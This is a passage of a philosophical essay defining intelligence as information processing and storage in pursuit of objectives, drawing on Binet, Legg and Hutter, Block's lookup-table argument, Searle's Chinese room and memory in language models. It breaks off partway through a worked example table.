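# Intelligence as information processing in pursuit of objectives, and what it would mean for AI to match human judgment

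## The definition and the ideas it rests on

In everyday use, intelligence is the mental ability to learn, reason, solve problems and cope with unfamiliar situations. Psychologists have tried to measure it for more than a century, mostly in people, and computer scientists have tried to build it into machines since the 1950s. Neither group has agreed on a definition. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) describe a 1986 survey in which two dozen experts gave two dozen different definitions.

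Under one family of definitions, a system is intelligent to the degree that it processes and stores information to reach objectives. "System" here can mean a person, a crow, a computer program, or perhaps an ant colony.

A woman steps off a train in a city she has never seen and wants to reach a friend's flat. She reads a street sign and turns left. In doing so she processes information, which means turning inputs and stored states into outputs in a way that depends on what those inputs and states carry information about. She responds differently to a sign for the harbor and a sign for the cathedral, even if they have the same size and color, because they carry information about different places. Storage means keeping information, for seconds or for years, so that it can affect later behavior. At this corner she needs both the house number, which she has remembered for ten minutes, and the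 ability to read, which she learned thirty years ago. An objective is a condition or quantity that a system's behavior tends to bring about or increase, whoever chose it. Her objective is to be at the flat, and the best evidence for that is that if roadworks close one street, she tries another and ends up at the same door. Being at the flat would still be her objective if an employer had sent her.

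The words "so as to" mean that the information processing must contribute to reaching the objective. A visitor who finds the flat by wandering at random has reached the objective without using information. A visitor with longer legs gets there sooner, but that doesn't make them more intelligent. Someone who memorizes every shop window along the way and is still lost at midnight has stored a lot of information that didn't help them find the flat.

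### Where the parts come from

Binet's *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905) set out the first modern intelligence scale, which was meant to identify schoolchildren of backward intelligence. According to Classics in the History of Psychology, an online archive, Binet and his colleague Simon tried out candidate tests on children aged two to twelve from schools, hospitals, orphanages and asylums, and kept thirty. Binet chose to test for one fundamental faculty: "This faculty is judgment, otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative". He also described it as the ability to adapt to circumstances.

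Binet argued for this largely by elimination. He held that the senses matter little, since Helen Keller was blind and deaf and very intelligent. He thought memory matters less than one would expect, because he was then observing a girl whose measured memory far exceeded his own but whom he classed as an imbecile (a clinical term at the time). This is only one case, and the classification was Binet's own, but it is still awkward for any definition that mentions storage. The three-part definition fits her case because it counts storage only so far as it helps the system reach objectives.

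David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard ones, included purpose in his definition of intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai quote his wording from the 1940s, which defines it as a person's overall capacity "to act purposefully, to think rationally and to deal effectively with his environment". Another psychologist, Lloyd Humphreys, included storage and processing. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) cites him as calling intelligence the result of "acquiring, storing in memory, retrieving, combining, comparing, and using in new contexts" both information and conceptual skills. By 1984 he was instead defining it as "the entire repertoire of acquired skills, knowledge, learning sets, and generalization tendencies" that a person has available at a given time, which is closer to an inventory than to a process.

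By the 1970s psychologists were borrowing directly from computing. Hunt (1979), in *Intelligence as an Information Processing Concept*, argued that any problem solver, "be it man or computer", needs mechanisms for storing, retrieving and transforming information, a program that applies them in a suitable order, and knowledge to work on. He also reported that measures of such processes predicted test scores only weakly. In one task people see two letters and decide whether they have the same name. The extra time they take over "A a" compared with "A A" gives an estimate of how fast they retrieve a well-learned association. Among college students and schoolchildren, that extra time correlated with test scores at only about −0.30. Hunt used a colleague's phrase, the ".3 barrier", for the general pattern. Within the normal range of ability, no single task of this kind explained more than about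 a tenth of the variation in intelligence scores, and batteries of them seldom correlated with verbal aptitude above 0.6. The same measures did separate groups that differed greatly in ability.

Hunt's explanation was that ordinary adults differ more in how they approach a problem than in how fast their basic mental processes run. He compared it to basketball, where height is a much better predictor of scoring for players who force their way under the basket than for those who shoot from a distance. If he was right, we can't infer a system's intelligence from its speed or memory size, and have to look at what its processing achieves.

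AI researchers arrived at similar definitions. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes physical means such as the traveler's legs. Hideyuki Nakashima defined it as "the ability to process information properly in a complex environment". In his account, nobody sets the criteria for "properly" in advance, and the system acquires them as it processes information. Unlike Wechsler's adult, who already has purposes, Nakashima's system has to discover at least part of what it is aiming at.

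### What some seventy definitions have in common

McCarthy's and Nakashima's definitions are among about seventy that Legg and Hutter collected from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent (a system that takes in observations and chooses actions) as it interacts with an environment (whatever the agent observes and acts on). It has to do with the agent's success at some goal. And it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. In their summary, intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also expressed as a formula.

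That list doesn't include processing or storage. Only four entries in the collection use the word "information", those of the Columbia Encyclopedia, Humphreys, Nakashima and the AI researcher Pei Wang. Five mention judgment. The information-processing definitions therefore agree with the majority about goals, but add a claim about the means of achieving them.

In *Universal Intelligence*, the longer companion to the collection, Legg and Hutter (2007) deliberately leave the means out of their definition. They treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, without specifying which ones are required, because some agents might succeed through capacities that humans lack. Gignac and Szodorai consider this a defect because a definition with no mechanism cannot distinguish what a computer does from the cognitive processes behind human intelligence. The three-part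 definition takes a middle position. It names information processing as the means, which is general enough to include both neurons and computer chips but excludes success that comes from luck or physical advantages such as long legs. It therefore needs an account of what counts as information processing, and that account should exclude a rock warming in the sun.

Definitions in this family differ in emphasis. *The Computational Theory of Intelligence* (2014) uses as its working definition an information-processing algorithm that begins by recording events in a memory. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang ties an information system's success at its goals to adaptation through experience. A larger disagreement is over whether to specify the objective. *Intelligence as information processing* (2021) does, describing an agent as intelligent if it transforms information in a way that increases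 the propagation of its own information. This definition has the advantage of applying to brains, swarms and computers. But Legg and Hutter had already noted a problem with a similar standard. If survival or the number of offspring measured success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Propagating information is broader than having offspring, so the objection does not necessarily apply, but it is a good reason to leave the objective open, as the three-part definition does.

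### Capacity, range and consciousness

The definition describes what a system does on a given occasion, but people usually use "intelligence" to mean a capacity, or what the system can do at its best. A traveler may get lost because she is tired or not much interested in arriving, and neither makes her less intelligent. Gignac and Szodorai's own definition refers to a "maximal capacity", and they report that overall intelligence correlates at only about 0.45 with how much people typically engage in intellectual activity.

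"Capacity" is also ambiguous. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a post for his Genetics and Human Agency project, complains that Wechsler in 1935 drifted into using the word as a synonym for "ability". A car trunk's capacity is how many suitcases it could hold, however many are in it now. Turkheimer thinks an IQ score measures current ability, like a count of the suitcases in the trunk, and that calling it a capacity tempts people to read it as a measure of potential. He says he is still looking for a good example of a tester who could identify someone functioning poorly and show that they had the potential to do much better.

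Legg and Hutter face the same difficulty in asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult makes fewer mistakes. It seems best to define "capacity" as what a system can currently do at its best, including learning. The child then scores high on some objectives and low on others, and we don't have to guess what it will be able to do as an adult. Capacity still has to be inferred from performance, which is all anyone can observe, so poor performance is evidence of low capacity only after ordinary explanations, such as a badly explained task, have been ruled out.

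The range of tasks a person or machine can do matters as much as their level of skill. Narrow ability is skill at a few tasks, while general intelligence is competence over a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Binet knew children with "partial aptitudes", such as a good musical memory or a knack for mechanical things, but he set these aside to measure general intelligence. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and he called this positive correlation the *g* factor, for "general intelligence". Because the correlation describes how people differ from one another, it doesn't guarantee that a machine that excels at one task will be good at others.

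The definition does not mention consciousness. James Drever's dictionary of psychology (1952), one of Legg and Hutter's sources, attributes intelligence to any animal or person who is "aware, however dimly, of the relevance of his behaviour to an objective". Without the requirement of awareness, this is close to the three-part definition. One reason to leave awareness out is that, as Legg and Hutter point out, defining intelligence in terms of consciousness or imagination only moves the problem, since those must then be defined. Keeping intelligence and consciousness apart takes effort, and philosophers seldom discuss one without the other, as Bui (2025) notes in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, following an earlier paper by Øygarden. A system could satisfy the definition with or without having experiences, and someone who thinks that only a conscious being is really intelligent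 is asking for a further property that the definition was never meant to capture.

### What such a definition is for, and how to test it

Legg and Hutter define intelligence so abstractly because they want to compare humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots on one scale. Existing human tests can't do this. An IQ score measures a person's performance relative to a group of people, which is little help when one machine may outperform another by orders of magnitude and next year's machines shift the whole distribution. Some intelligence tests also include recalling digits and doing sums, which are trivial for a computer. Tests for animals are designed too much around humans. Rats, for example, learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses. Gignac and Szodorai observe that the most common definition of AI, the ability of machines to do what typically takes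 human intelligence, is circular.

Intelligence may not fit on "one scale." Binet warned that his own scale did not measure intelligence the way we measure length; it only ranked people, which was enough for practical needs. Even ranking is difficult when one system is better at proving theorems and another is better at finding its way around an unfamiliar city, because somebody has to decide how much each ability counts. Legg and Hutter accept that this weighting problem is fundamental and applies to machines as well as people.

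Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, evaluates definitions using four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to the way people already use the word, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Carnap thought that proposed definitions of this sort are more or less satisfactory rather than right or wrong. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 meters, for example, would be exact and simple, but it would not capture what people mean by the word. Similarity need not be perfect, though. "Fish" once included whales and seals, and zoologists replaced that usage with a narrower concept that was more useful to science.

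A rough check of the definition is whether it includes the clear cases, excludes the clear non-cases and explains the difference. It includes the traveler. It excludes a library, which contains more information than she ever will, because a library does nothing with its contents and there is no condition that its behavior tends to bring about. A regression model, discussed in *What is Intelligence?* by the Canadian AI institute Amii, is a harder case. The model is a formula, fitted to data, that predicts one quantity from others. It stores information in its weights, it turns new inputs into predictions, and the fitting reduces its error, which looks like an objective. All three parts of the definition seem to be present, but Amii was unwilling to call the model intelligent because a single regression model performs a single task.

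Intelligence under this definition probably comes in degrees, and the regression model has very little of it. Processing, storage and objectives alone don't explain why it has so little. The explanation has to be range, meaning how many different objectives a system can reach and in how many circumstances, including ones that are new to it. Read this way, the definition handles the regression model, though it counts the model as slightly intelligent when most people would say it isn't intelligent at all. As with Carnap's fish, this departure from ordinary usage may be justified if the definition does better elsewhere.

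Three claims depend on whether it does. The first is that this is a workable definition of intelligence, one that classifies the hard cases as well as the library and the traveler. The second is that judgment, which Binet considered central to intelligence and the definition doesn't mention, is an exercise of intelligence in this sense. Deciding a particular case that no available rule settles would then be one more way of processing information toward an objective. The third is that human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at essentially all tasks. Any one of these claims could be false without the others being false. For example, someone might accept the first but reject the second because good judgment includes knowing which objectives are worth having, and the definition takes objectives as given.

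## What counts as processing and storing information

Information processing requires outputs to depend on what the inputs and stored states carry information about. This requirement should exclude rivers, even though how much water a river delivers to the sea today depends on how much rain fell last week. If that counted as information processing, nearly everything would, and the phrase would add nothing to a definition of intelligence.

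One way to apply that requirement is to replace an input with a physically different signal that carries the same information, change whatever reads it, and see whether the rest of the system behaves as before. The woman looking for her friend's flat passes this test, because a passer-by could tell her the name of the street and she would turn left just as she did on reading the sign. A thermostat passes too. In an old one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch that starts the boiler. If an electronic sensor replaced the strip, the boiler could still start at the same temperature. A river that rises when it rains fails the test, because rain raises it by adding water, which a radio message reporting the same rainfall wouldn't do.

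The riverbed is a harder case because last year's flood cut a channel that steers this year's water, which looks a lot like storage. But the channel steers the water by physically obstructing it. A written record of the flood wouldn't divert any water unless somebody used it to dig the channel again. The same reasoning applies to a rock warming in the sun.

A pocket calculator processes information, since its keys stand for numbers and a microphone could replace them. So does a database that takes a name and returns an address, though without its search program it would only store information, as a library does. Thermostats and calculators can process information without having general intelligence, because processing is only one part of the definition, and a calculator has very little range. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a 2026 post on a philosophy news site, quotes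 four researchers who write in *Nature* that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence "despite superhuman ability at calculations".

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more radical worry in 1988 when he argued that every ordinary physical system carries out every finite computation, because someone can always label its successive states to match the steps. By this argument, a wall calculates your income tax. But labels attached afterward fit only one run. They don't settle what the wall would have done if your income had been different, so they can't make its result depend on the input.

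### Block's lookup table

A database that could answer everything would be a more serious problem. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), imagined one in order to refute a view he drew from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. His argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, whatever they may be.
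2. People can type only so much in an hour, so there are only finitely many possible hour-long conversations.
3. A large enough team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible throughout.
4. A simple machine could hold the list, find a conversation that begins the way the present one has, and type out its next line. It would reply sensibly to anything the judge typed.
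5. That machine is not intelligent. It has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. So a capacity for sensible replies isn't enough for intelligence, and it matters what kind of processing produces them.

By "intelligent" Block means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

The argument depends mostly on step 5. Block supports it by pointing out that if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation and wrote it down. He compares the machine to a man who seems to be a genius because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, when he is only copying each one's moves against the other. Block thinks the machine lacks intelligence because its processing is so elementary, not because its cleverness is borrowed. A lookup table that came into being by cosmic accident, with no programmers to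 borrow from, would be just as stupid, because it would process information in the same way. Nor does his objection apply to every programmed machine, since one with its own general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, whoever built it.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes step 5. Suppose a computer model of a human mind is possible and intelligent. It can pass through only finitely many states in an hour, so an automatic procedure could work out in advance what the model would do after every possible input and write the results down as an enormous branching tree, which is Block's table. McDermott thinks that if we credit the model with beliefs and intelligence, we should also credit the table with them, because it is an "optimized" version of the model that differs mainly in having a shorter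 lifespan.

This makes step 5 less obvious but doesn't refute it. The transformation preserves the model's behavior, but the dispute is about whether preserving behavior also preserves intelligence. Someone on Block's side can say that the thinking happened while the procedure was filling in the tree, and that only retrieval happens during the conversation.

Block's argument supports the three-part definition in one way, because a definition that mentions processing allows us to distinguish a person from a table that succeeds as widely. By Legg and Hutter's standard, which is based only on success, the two are equally intelligent. But the table does process information. It gives different replies to different questions, the replies fit what the questions are about, and it would pass the carrier-swapping test as easily as the address database. The table can therefore count as less intelligent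 than the person under the three-part definition only if processing comes in degrees.

### Does it matter that the table couldn't exist?

Suppose the judge and the machine together type 1,000 characters, around 200 words, using only the 26 letters and a space. There are 27^1000 possible strings, or about 10^1431, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Most of those strings are gibberish, but excluding the gibberish still leaves an enormous number. Block assumed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 twenty-word sentences make sense, which gives 10^1500 strings for a conversation of 100 sentences. McDermott estimated 10^17,500 branching points for a conversation of fifty exchanges of realistic length.

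Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that the machine is logically possible and asks how long a conversation a physically possible one could sustain. The number of conversations a table has to cover grows exponentially with their length, so the length it can cover grows only with the logarithm of its storage. Shieber allows one bit of storage for every smallest meaningful volume of space, rounds the capacity of the universe up to 10^200 bits, and puts English at about five bits per word. The table could then cover about 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refines this to about 37 seconds for a table as large as the universe. A universe ten times older would add only 0.6 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine lowers the limit to 27 seconds, and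 a stricter physical limit on information storage lowers it to 18. With a terabit in every cubic centimeter, a table one mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting under the Daily Nous post, says it is "true but beside the point" that the table would be impossibly large. He means that the example is about the concept of intelligence. If an unintelligent system of any size could produce the right behavior, then intelligence is not the same thing as producing that behavior. Block made much the same point in 1981, arguing that a claim about what intelligence *is* must hold even in cases that are merely conceivable.

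Maudlin is right to reject that sort of claim, but few people who run conversational tests think the behavior itself is intelligence. They treat it as evidence of intelligence, and the size matters a great deal to how strong that evidence is, because a long enough conversation rules out pure memorization about as firmly as experience can rule out anything.

Maudlin then says large language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs needn't be bigger than the visible universe. The lookup table example doesn't support this. If we know the table is unintelligent, it's because we know it only looks things up. A language model with 10^12 parameters holds roughly 10^13 bits, and by Shieber's arithmetic a pure lookup table of that size could only cover conversations of about nine words. So language models must do something different from Block's machine in a long conversation,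 and anyone who thinks they are unintelligent needs a separate argument.

### Outputs per bit of description

Shieber excludes the table by requiring that the system not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had anticipated this condition and argued that adding it concedes his point, since it concerns what happens inside the machine. He also thought it would exclude either too little or too much, because human brains may only postpone an exponential explosion rather than avoid it. The first objection doesn't affect a definition that already mentions processing. The second suggests that the condition should be a matter of degree.

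Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes such a measure. The "intelligence density" of a system *S* is

*I*(*S*) = log *N*(*S*) / *C*(*S*)

where *N* is the number of independent outputs that the system can give in response to different inputs, and *C* is the length of the full description of the system, including its program and data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help you write a shorter description of the other. A river scores close to zero because its flow down a 31-degree slope is almost entirely predictable from its flow down a 30-degree slope, so it has in effect one output. A single logic gate has two outputs and a description of about four bits, which gives it a density of 0.25.

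Choi is most interested in how the density changes as the range of inputs grows. A multiplication table of the 100 single-digit products, at seven bits each, takes 700 bits and has a density of about 0.01. If the table is extended to 100 by 100, the description grows a hundredfold while the logarithm of *N* only doubles, so the density falls to about 0.0002. (Choi prints 0.00005, which seems to be a slip, but the density still falls.) The method children learn at school needs the small table plus about 100 bits of rules for carrying, about 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. Its density for two *n*-digit numbers is about 6.6*n*/800, which rises without limit. Choi says that a system *knows* a domain when its number of independent outputs can grow without bound while its description stays the same size, and that otherwise it memorizes or merely computes.

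The formula gives a density of about 10^−400 for a small version of Block's machine, which stores a reply for every 100-word conversation over a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A brain that could produce the same variety of replies from 10^14 bits, Choi's figure for its synapses, would score about 10^−11, which is about 10^389 times higher. So the measure distinguishes the machine from the person even for conversations of limited length, where neither has unlimited outputs.

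The measure therefore excludes tables, but as a definition of intelligence it has trouble with other cases. Choi concedes that a truly random source passes, since its outputs are completely independent, and that the measure doesn't include correctness. A canyon seems to pass too, because it returns a different echo for every different shout, and its description doesn't get longer as the shouts do. A program that prints back whatever you type does even better because it is so short. Choi could answer that density is always relative to a domain and that this program can only copy, but by this measure it would still use its description more efficiently than a program that multiplies.

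Counting outputs can also understate what a system does. A program that tests whether a number is prime can handle numbers of any length, yet it only ever answers "yes" or "no". If we count its outputs the way Choi counts those of the logic gate, *N* is always two. The same would be true of a magistrate who says only "guilty" or "not guilty". Counting the answers to long lists of questions, instead of single answers, might fix this.

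The three-part definition can exclude the random source and the canyon, because nothing they put out is there to bring about any condition. It can also include Choi's idea that processing counts for more when a system reuses a fixed procedure on new cases than when it needs a new entry for each. Block's table then has a great deal of storage but very little processing, and so very little intelligence. This wouldn't exclude every system Block doubted. He was also inclined to call a computer unintelligent if it calculated the path of every particle in your body and typed whatever you would have typed. That computer would pass because it reuses a compact procedure, but Shieber reports that Block later said this part of his paper went too far.

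### The Chinese room

People often mention John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, together with Block's objection, but Searle's target is all symbol processing, however sophisticated, while Block's was one very crude kind. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass him questions in Chinese through a slot, and by following the rules for matching and arranging symbols, he passes back answers that a native speaker could have written. Searle argues that the man doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and that since a computer running a program does nothing more than he does, running a program can't be sufficient for understanding.

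The best-known answer is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only a component and that the whole system of man, rulebook and room understands. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders can respond that two systems would now share one head, and that the man's ignorance shows nothing about whether the other system understands. Neither side has a test that could settle the dispute. Choi objects that the systems reply gives no way to locate or measure the understanding, and looks instead at what the rulebook must contain. People can ask for the product of any two numbers, and a finite book can't list every product, so the book must include a general method. That seems right if there is no limit on the length of the questions, but it shows only that the room generalizes, which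 Searle could accept while still denying that anyone in the room understands.

Searle's argument has little force against a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention understanding. The room uses a general method to turn questions into fitting answers, and its behavior tends to bring about a condition, namely that people get good answers in Chinese. It is intelligent to some degree even if Searle is right about everything else. The phrase "carry information about" doesn't make understanding a requirement, since a tree's rings carry information about its age without the tree understanding anything. The definition requires only that the room's answers vary in the right way with what the questions are about, and they do because whoever wrote the rulebook designed it that way.

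For anyone who holds that intelligence includes understanding, the Chinese room is an argument against the definition. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, partly agree. They think that symbols need "grounding", a consistent causal connection with things outside the symbols, and that an agent can get it by acting in an environment, even a purely digital one, and observing the results. Their reason has more to do with objectives than with meaning. They argue that without such a connection, a system has no basis for treating one state of the world as better than another.

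### Weights, working memory and lasting memory

Storage raises fewer philosophical puzzles than processing, but it takes several forms. A language model, like the traveler, relies on both old knowledge and recent information. The old knowledge is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while people use the model. The recent information is in its working memory, the text of the current session, which the model consults as it produces each new word and loses when the session ends.

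Choi counts only the fixed part of a system toward its description and treats working memory as scratch paper. This is reasonable because someone who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper usually fails without it, even though they know the same rules of multiplication in both cases.

A model's weights and its current session don't include lasting memory of what happened in earlier sessions. A person who has worked in an office for a month knows which colleague to ask and which printer jams, but a model that has only its weights and its session starts each new session without that kind of knowledge. One 2025 assessment gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of zero for long-term memory storage.

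One of the two main ways to supply what is missing is for the harness, the software around the model, to let it save notes and read them later. Ma and Narayanan imagine such a model running on a server. It uses files as its memory, builds its own tools, and tries to earn a certain amount of money online by tracking which kinds of work pay best. They count this as learning from experience, which they define as an agent's capacity to "autonomously modify its internal or external states" in pursuit of a goal, so changing a file counts just as changing the model does.

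The other way is to keep changing the weights after release, which researchers call continual learning. This can store things that are hard to put in a note, such as a sense of how a client likes her letters written. The usual problem is that a network trained on new material tends to lose some of what it learned before. Notes don't have that problem, but they contain only what the model selected to record, and they help only if it finds and reads them at the right time.

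### Forgetting everything between sessions

Lacking lasting memory might make a system less intelligent, or only less useful. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models' failure to recall earlier conversations with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think such deficits stop anyone from being generally intelligent.

The case of Henry Molaison, the most famous amnesic patient, supports him up to a point. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterward Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of events. He could follow a conversation but forget a few minutes later that it had taken place. Yet in 1955 he scored 112 on an IQ test, somewhat above average. Any definition that strictly required lasting memory would imply that he had stopped being intelligent, which would be an odd conclusion.

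Still, he could no longer do many of the things that intelligence lets people do. He couldn't have learned his way around a new city after a month of living there, built up a business, or noticed that a friend had been getting sadder since spring. If intelligence depends partly on the range of objectives a system can reach, and capacity includes the capacity to learn, then he had lost some of his intelligence. An IQ test would hardly show the loss, because it lasts only an hour or two. The same is true of a language model that does brilliantly on tasks that fit inside a session but falls short on those that depend on accumulated experience.

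"Only less useful" is the right description when notes would make up the difference. A model that no longer has your address is like the person without a pencil, because a file containing the address solves the problem. The description is wrong when no note would be enough, as with some of the skills Molaison could still acquire. Over several days he got steadily better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day the task seemed new to him. A page of instructions wouldn't have given him that improvement, which came from practice that changed something in his brain. A model with fixed weights and a folder of notes has roughly the opposite abilities. It can retrieve exactly what happened on Tuesday, but it has to work out again whatever it can't write down.

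## What counts as pursuing an objective

The echoing canyon failed the three-part definition because its output isn't there to bring about any condition. The definition therefore depends on what counts as an objective, and that word is easy to stretch. Someone could say that a marble in a bowl has the objective of reaching the bottom, since it tends to come to rest there and rolls back if pushed up the side. They could also say that a man asleep on a bench has the objective of staying there, since he tends to do so. If whatever a system ends up doing can count as its objective, then every system achieves its objective, and the definition can't rank some systems as more intelligent than others.

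We need evidence of a system's objective besides the result. An objective is *represented* if something inside the system stands for the condition to be achieved and the system uses it to guide its behavior. It is *supplied* if a designer or user wants the condition and builds or instructs the system to bring it about. It is *ascribed* if an observer attributes it to the system because doing so predicts what the system will do.

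The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this last practice taking the intentional stance. You assume that the thing is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. You can do this with anything. Dennett's example was a lectern, which we could describe as wanting to stay where it is. He thought this description was useless, since everybody already knew the lectern would stay put. An ascribed objective is worth taking seriously when it helps us predict things that would be hard to predict without it.

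### A thermostat, evolution, a chess program and a chatbot

A thermostat's dial, set to 20 degrees, is about the simplest example of a represented objective, since turning it changes the temperature the device steers toward. The householder supplied that objective. Ascribing a desire for warmth to the thermostat also works, but it predicts nothing new for anyone who knows the wiring. If somebody puts a lamp under the thermostat and warms its sensor, the boiler stays off and the room gets cold, which isn't what the householder wanted. Under the definition, the device's objective is 20 degrees at its own sensor, because that is what its behavior tends to bring about.

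Natural selection has only an ascribed objective. It doesn't store a description of a well-adapted animal for later generations to approach, and, religious views aside, nobody supplied it with one. Biologists often reason as if selection were an engineer trying to get genes copied, and this predicts a good deal, for example that animals living in dark caves will tend to lose their eyes over many generations. Evolution is an awkward case for the definition. It seems to have some intelligence, because genomes keep information about which bodies reproduced and the process fits organisms to new surroundings, but it needs a whole generation to try anything out. Its objective also differs from the objectives of the creatures it produces. For example, people use contraception to avoid having children.

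For a chess program, the three kinds of evidence mostly agree. The programmers want it to win, it contains a rule for scoring positions, and the best way to predict its next move, if you can't calculate as deeply as it does, is to assume that its goal is to win and that it will find a good way to do so. The three disagree if the scoring rule is bad. For example, a program that overvalues pawns will take them even when doing so loses the game.

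A chatbot is the messiest case of the four. Its developer supplied objectives in training, roughly to predict text and then to give answers that score well, and usually adds standing instructions. The user supplies another objective with each request, which may conflict with the developer's. The request is in working memory as text, but nobody can point to one place in the weights that does the job of a chess program's scoring rule. Ascribing objectives to chatbots works very well, though people may do it too readily. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, warns that people readily credit simple machines with minds, and mentions ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and a vending machine that is supposedly "taking a long time to think" about someone's hot chocolate.

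*Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework* (2025) separates systems that only give an impression of goal-directed behavior from those that produce and maintain themselves, which currently arguably include only living things. That difference is real, but a system doesn't need to maintain itself to have an objective in the sense used here. If a coding model's first repair fails and it tries others until the program runs, a running program is its objective, even though the model doesn't maintain itself. Seeing the ocean is not an objective of a chatbot that types that it longs to see it but does nothing that would get it any closer.

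The definition doesn't depend on who chose the objective, so when the evidence conflicts, we have to judge by behavior. We can do this by seeing how something responds to obstacles, as the roadworks let us do with the woman looking for her friend's flat. If the bench is tipped, the sleeping man does nothing to stay on it. The marble does return after a push, but the definition still excludes it because it processes no information. Something can also have an objective and fail to achieve it. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster is still trying to win, and her moves give her a better chance than random ones would.

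### Success that one could expect

Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, considers a system intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives, given what it has observed. Müller and Cannon (2021) quote this definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* as typical of how AI researchers think.

A story in Legg and Hutter shows why the word "expect" matters. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or no?" If you say yes, you get the note, and if you say no, he keeps it. He then moves on to the next note. By the thirteenth round any sensible person is saying yes every time. You don't know that if you say yes in that round, he will pull out a gun and shoot you. Someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and live. The dead player was still the more intelligent one, as Russell's formulation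 implies. The formulation also gives no credit to the visitor who finds the flat by wandering at random.

Russell's formulation doesn't specify how many objectives an agent must be good at achieving, or in how many situations. For example, a chess program's moves are very likely to achieve its objective, but it can't do anything except play chess.

### Legg and Hutter's measure, term by term

Legg and Hutter deal with this by adding up an agent's success over every environment that a computer could simulate:

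Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Υ (capital upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent *π*. An agent is any rule that takes the history so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The sum Σ runs over all computable environments *μ*, where an environment is a rule that takes the history and returns an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent guesses how many will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may do better, and an agent that keeps count of the results will learn this.

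*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter use reward because an agent may not understand language and needs some signal to learn what the goal is. We train dogs with treats for the same reason. So every objective in the formula is supplied to the agent. They admit that it would be more accurate to have a separate goal system that generates rewards based on the state of the world, but they include it in the environment for simplicity. Giving the agent control of its own rewards wouldn't work, because the perfect agent would award itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

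Which agent does better can also depend on when their rewards are totalled. One agent might earn 0.9 in every round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds as it explores and then earns 1.0 in each round after that. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second is ahead by 936 to 900. To avoid choosing a time horizon, Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so how much early success matters is determined by how each environment gives out its rewards.

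*K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment on some fixed computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. The environments need unequal weights because infinitely many of them can't count equally and still give a finite total. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on a test. Because simple environments get much more weight, agents that make the simpler guess do better on average.

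By this measure Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very little intelligence. Chess, the one environment where it does well, has a small weight, and it fails in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which action has been best rewarded after each observation and follows the table nine times out of ten. Storing information raises the score, although the formula has no term for it. For example, the crude agent can't handle an environment that rewards it only for doing the opposite of what it did last time, but an agent that also records its recent actions can.

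### A small example, and what happens when the weights change

Suppose there were only three environments, A, B and C, and two agents. The specialist gets full reward in A and nothing elsewhere, while the generalist gets 0.6 everywhere.

| Environment | *K* | Weight, 2^(−*K*) | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
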